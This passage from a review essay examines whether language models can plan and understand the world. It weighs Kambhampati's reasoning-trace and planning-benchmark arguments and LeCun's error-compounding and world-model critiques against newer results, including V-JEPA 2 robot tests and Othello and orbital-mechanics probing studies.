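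They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct paths. The cave-maze model trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the main maze experiment, traces stayed about 97–98% valid. Training can therefore improve answers without improving traces, though it doesn't always make traces worse.

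When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path through a familiar maze, it also produced a valid trace 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that this figure would be 100% if valid traces were necessary for correct answers, but the link was still strong. It weakened on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with less training data, the model solved only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and barely half of those solutions had a valid trace.

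The experiment shows that a small model can benefit from writing a trace that means nothing to a reader, but models may still use a meaningful trace when they have one. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that on tasks such as multiplication, removing the words from a trace and keeping the intermediate numbers made little difference, so the useful content there seems to be the stored results. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two findings by suggesting that a trace may carry information from one step of a model's computation to the next, even if its ordinary English meaning misleads a reader.

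The maze models were also far smaller and more specialized than the best commercial models. They had about 380 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned a single task. The researchers got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, but they had no access to the training data or exact methods behind the best commercial models. A model that solves unfamiliar physics problems may depend on the content of its trace in ways that a maze model does not.

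Kambhampati concludes that a sensible-looking trace is no reason to trust an answer. This is a narrower claim than his paper's title suggests, because he doesn't say that traces are always meaningless. He cites an experiment from his group in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one after seeing the trace or a summary of it. That is a good reason to judge a model's expertise by examining its answers rather than by how it appears to think.

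### Frontier models against classical planners

The results on planning itself have changed far more since 2024. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight competition domains, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later updated with 2026 models. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

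The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
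| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the tasks used ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than the winners of the 2023 planning competition. With disguised names, it solved only 14 fewer, a drop of 5.7%, and finished three tasks behind the best planner. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

The results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power than the planners, which often needed only seconds on one processor core. The planners are still much better at finding the shortest possible plan.

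In its traces, Gemini consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains and never named the other four. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Recognition does not seem to explain its success, because the disguise did not lower its score more in the domains it did not recognize. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

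This evidence relies on reading reasoning traces, which Kambhampati warns against, and a model might recognize a domain without writing its name. Even so, it is hard to see how a model could assemble similar plans from its training data into valid plans, sometimes hundreds of steps long, for new tasks with meaningless names.

Models may still retrieve methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of unstacking every block onto the table and then building the goal from scratch. But it had to apply the strategy to a new arrangement without making an illegal move. Human experts also learn standard methods and apply them to new cases, and we still say they can plan.

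At least one model now scores close to the maximum on PlanBench itself. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner, scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld and between 96.8% and 99.2% on three other sets. These scores are weaker evidence than results on the new tasks, because PlanBench has been public since 2022. The researchers also used another language model to grade the plans, and its grades varied between runs.

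GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3% on the same Mystery Blocksworld test, but this may be weak support for Kambhampati. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, averaged 76.6% across the four sets, so GPT-5.4's low score may be due more to how the researchers ran it than to its ability.

Weaker models still have many of the old problems. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best setup solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan before acting. When models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt, no model solved more than 40%.

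Acting step by step should not have been harder, since a model could have made the whole plan first and then carried it out, but the models mostly acted without checking the current state. They also recognized fewer than 10% of impossible tasks. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether frontier models have become better at recognizing impossible tasks, which an expert needs to be able to do.

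In the version of *Stop Anthropomorphizing* published at ICML in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues offer an explanation for the improvement. They describe training reasoning models as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". A checker marks the model's answers during training, so part of LLM-Modulo's checking has in effect moved into the model. They cite a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence means shifting the testing of guesses into the guessing itself.

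This explanation fits the results, but it removes much of the contrast between planning and retrieval. A model that has learned from a checker to produce valid plans for new, disguised tasks can plan in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever happens inside it. "LLMs can't plan" was a fair summary of the ordinary models of 2024, but it is wrong about the best models of 2026.

Kambhampati still wants outside checks wherever the answer matters, and he discussed verifiers again in a July 2026 talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. The newer results support him. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and few people could spot a single illegal move in a 200-step plan without a program. Human experts can't guarantee their plans either, so the lack of a guarantee is a reason to check a model's work, but it doesn't show that the model is less than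 an expert.

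## LeCun: can a language model understand without a world model?

Kambhampati's planning problems come with written rules, but LeCun is more interested in situations without them, such as a glass tipping over on a table. People can foresee what will happen because they have a mental model of how things behave, and LeCun thinks language models lack one.

In a March 2025 interview on Big Technology Podcast, *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, he applied this to expertise. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. He predicted that with enough training data, language models might answer any question a reasonable person would ask, and that it would feel like having a PhD sitting next to you. But he said you would really have "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability" that could not invent solutions to new problems, which in his view is what a PhD does.

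LeCun added that research takes people who ask good questions, people who solve problems, and people who remember that a textbook from a hundred years ago has solutions to similar equations. He thought language models were good only at remembering.

### Do errors pile up with every token?

LeCun's best-known argument concerns how language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) supposed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

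$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. On the slide, LeCun called these models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He was still making this argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

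Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is fine. The argument's doubtful assumptions are that errors are independent of one another and that a model can't recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

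The risk also varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens hold a long text together, and cites an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend much on distant context. If a 100-token answer had nine such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest had no chance of error, the answer would be correct 91% of the time.

Reasoning models can also correct a mistake before they give their answer. If a model repaired 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. Claude wrote 14 million tokens while finding the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. Under LeCun's formula, a 50% chance of success at that length requires at most about one fatal error per 20 million tokens. Models make ordinary mistakes far more often than that, so they must recover from most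 of them.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the errors that a model doesn't catch add up, though it is hard to say how fast. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyzes how an early error corrupts what follows, but it assumes that later tokens never undo the error, which is the point in dispute.

OpenAI's figures for its research agents allow a rough check. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they should have finished about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they finished 35%. Although the two groups contained different tasks, the success rate seems to have fallen less than it would under a constant risk.

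### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun also argues that text holds too little information about the world. In the Big Technology Podcast interview, he estimated that a large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or about $10^{14}$ bytes. A person reading 12 hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun puts the data flowing through the two optic nerves at about 2 megabytes per second, which gives

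$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, a small child has taken in as much data as the biggest language models. Babies learn from only months of it that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist. LeCun concludes that AI won't reach human level by training on text alone.

But a byte count measures volume, and much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still become experts, though they learn about objects by touch, which LeCun also mentions. His comparison shows that children have a huge source of data that a text-only model lacks, but not how much of that data someone needs to understand, say, number theory. Many language models now also train on images and video.

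The matter is hard to settle by quizzing models about everyday physics. The podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a sheet of paper level with both hands and let go with his left. ChatGPT answered that the paper would float toward his left hand. Two years later, it correctly answered that the left side would drop. LeCun replied that OpenAI might have trained the model on that question, and that there are infinitely many others. He may be right, but someone could use the same reply to explain away any correct answer to a question already asked in public.

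### Planning by prediction

LeCun sees planning as the main use of a world model. A planner has to predict the result of each possible action and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. He thinks people do this without words. If you imagine a cube and turn it by 90 degrees, you can tell that it will look the same.

LeCun said in 2025 that language models have no built-in way to search like this. Developers can have a model write many answers and use a separate system to pick a good one, but he compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking which version works. The comparison no longer fits well, because the best models now write valid plans of hundreds of steps without tools. But those planning problems come with an exact description of what every action does, which a robot in a kitchen has to learn for itself.

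LeCun proposes learning a world model with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model can assign a probability to each of about 100,000 possible next tokens, but nobody knows a practical way to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable. When a cup tips over, you know the water will spill but not what shape the puddle will be.

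JEPA therefore predicts an abstract summary of what is missing instead of the pixels. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta team that included LeCun trained such a system by hiding parts of each video. One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part *x* into a list of numbers called a representation. A second encoder, *Ē*, does the same for the full video *y*. A predictor *P* then tries to work out the representation of the hidden parts, and training reduces the total difference between the prediction and the target:

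$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

The system could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every video the same representation. To prevent this, the researchers made the second encoder a copy of the first that is updated slowly and never trained directly.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Video alone doesn't teach a system what a robot's commands do, so the team trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of what the camera will record after a given sequence of actions.

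To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program looks for the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ that minimize

$$\lVert P(a_1, \ldots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where *s* is the position of the robot's gripper, *z* represents the current view, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ represents the goal picture. The program tries 800 candidates, refines them over ten rounds, carries out the first action, and then looks again and replans.

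The team tested it on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
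| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, although Cosmos was so slow that the researchers tested only a tenth as many candidate actions with it.

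V-JEPA 2-AC could do something a text-only model can't, but it was far from planning the way a person does. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, so it did not have to work out the order of the steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The predictions of LeCun's robot planner became less accurate the further ahead they went, because each one builds on the last. LeCun considers this kind of accumulating error fatal to language models, but if it is a reason to give up on them, it counts against his planner too. Researchers may be able to manage the error by checking the world after every action, but language models can also check their work as they go.

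Quentin Garrido, one of the V-JEPA 2 researchers, now works at AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta. At a conference in Seoul in October 2026, Garrido proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which quickly choose a robot's movements from images and instructions. He cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, according to 김 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea report *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*.

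### Othello boards and planets

LeCun's argument assumes that a model trained to predict text won't form a good world model. Researchers have tested this with small networks and simple worlds. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. The network learned to make legal moves with high accuracy, though its training data didn't include the board.

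The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the positions of the discs from the model's internal activity, and it did so accurately. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activity to represent a different board. The model's moves changed to suit the new board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the model's internal representation of the board helps cause its moves.

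In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This let them steer its moves with simple arithmetic on its internal activity. So a network can build a model of a small world from sequences of symbols alone.

Having such a model is different from applying it to a new problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a little further training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

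$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fit them, they got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The network could continue orbits but had not learned the law that produces them.

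Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. But the networks had still learned something about the board from predicting moves. A network of the type used in language models correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time if it had first trained on games, and 75% of the time if it had not.

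In a smaller test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path around the sun and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and mostly did so badly. A physicist might guess an inverse-square law and check it by multiplying each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, which should give the same number every time. Newton's law was surely in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

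Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the main failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, much as Kepler did.

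When the researchers also limited the network to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces. In Newton's physics, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity, and a network can work out the velocity from the last two positions. The researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose this limit, so the network didn't discover gravity unaided.

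These results contradict the idea that a system can't learn a world model by predicting sequences. They support LeCun's more modest claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a world model and that a system's design affects what it learns.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which builds world models using JEPA. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report on a July conference, presents his reasons for considering language models a dead end. He has a financial interest in being right. But he proposed JEPA in 2022, and he was showing the "doomed" slide while he worked for Meta, which was building its own language models, so his views seem to have led to the company.

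On October 12, 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. Jo (2026) also reports, in the Korea Herald article *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, that LeCun thinks language models capture knowledge from text, images and video well but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect.

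*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Korea Herald's coverage, relays LeCun's explanation that predicting the next word works well in coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences. Most information about the real world, he said, is much harder to predict. He also pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

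At the same event, he said that current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). This is considerably narrower than his claim in March 2025 that language models could not invent solutions to new problems, when he made no exception for mathematics.

The older claim had become hard to defend because AI had by then solved open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted two weeks after he spoke, and the Riemann hypothesis was then proved in November.

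In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that a mathematician guided the Riemann proof for months, but Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on its own.

"Predictable" is an odd word for proofs that specialists had failed to find. LeCun may mean that mathematics uses a limited set of symbols under fixed rules, so a model can learn from text what each step does. If so, a language model could have a good enough model of mathematics without having one of kitchens and roads. His objection would then apply mainly to experts who must predict physical events, such as surgeons and bench chemists, and much less to mathematicians and theoretical physicists.

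Robots are also an imperfect test of understanding, even for physical work. A robot can fail at a chore because its hands are clumsy or it has had little practice, and a person can understand an operation without being able to perform it. A more direct test would be to have a model predict the results of unfamiliar experiments before anyone runs them.
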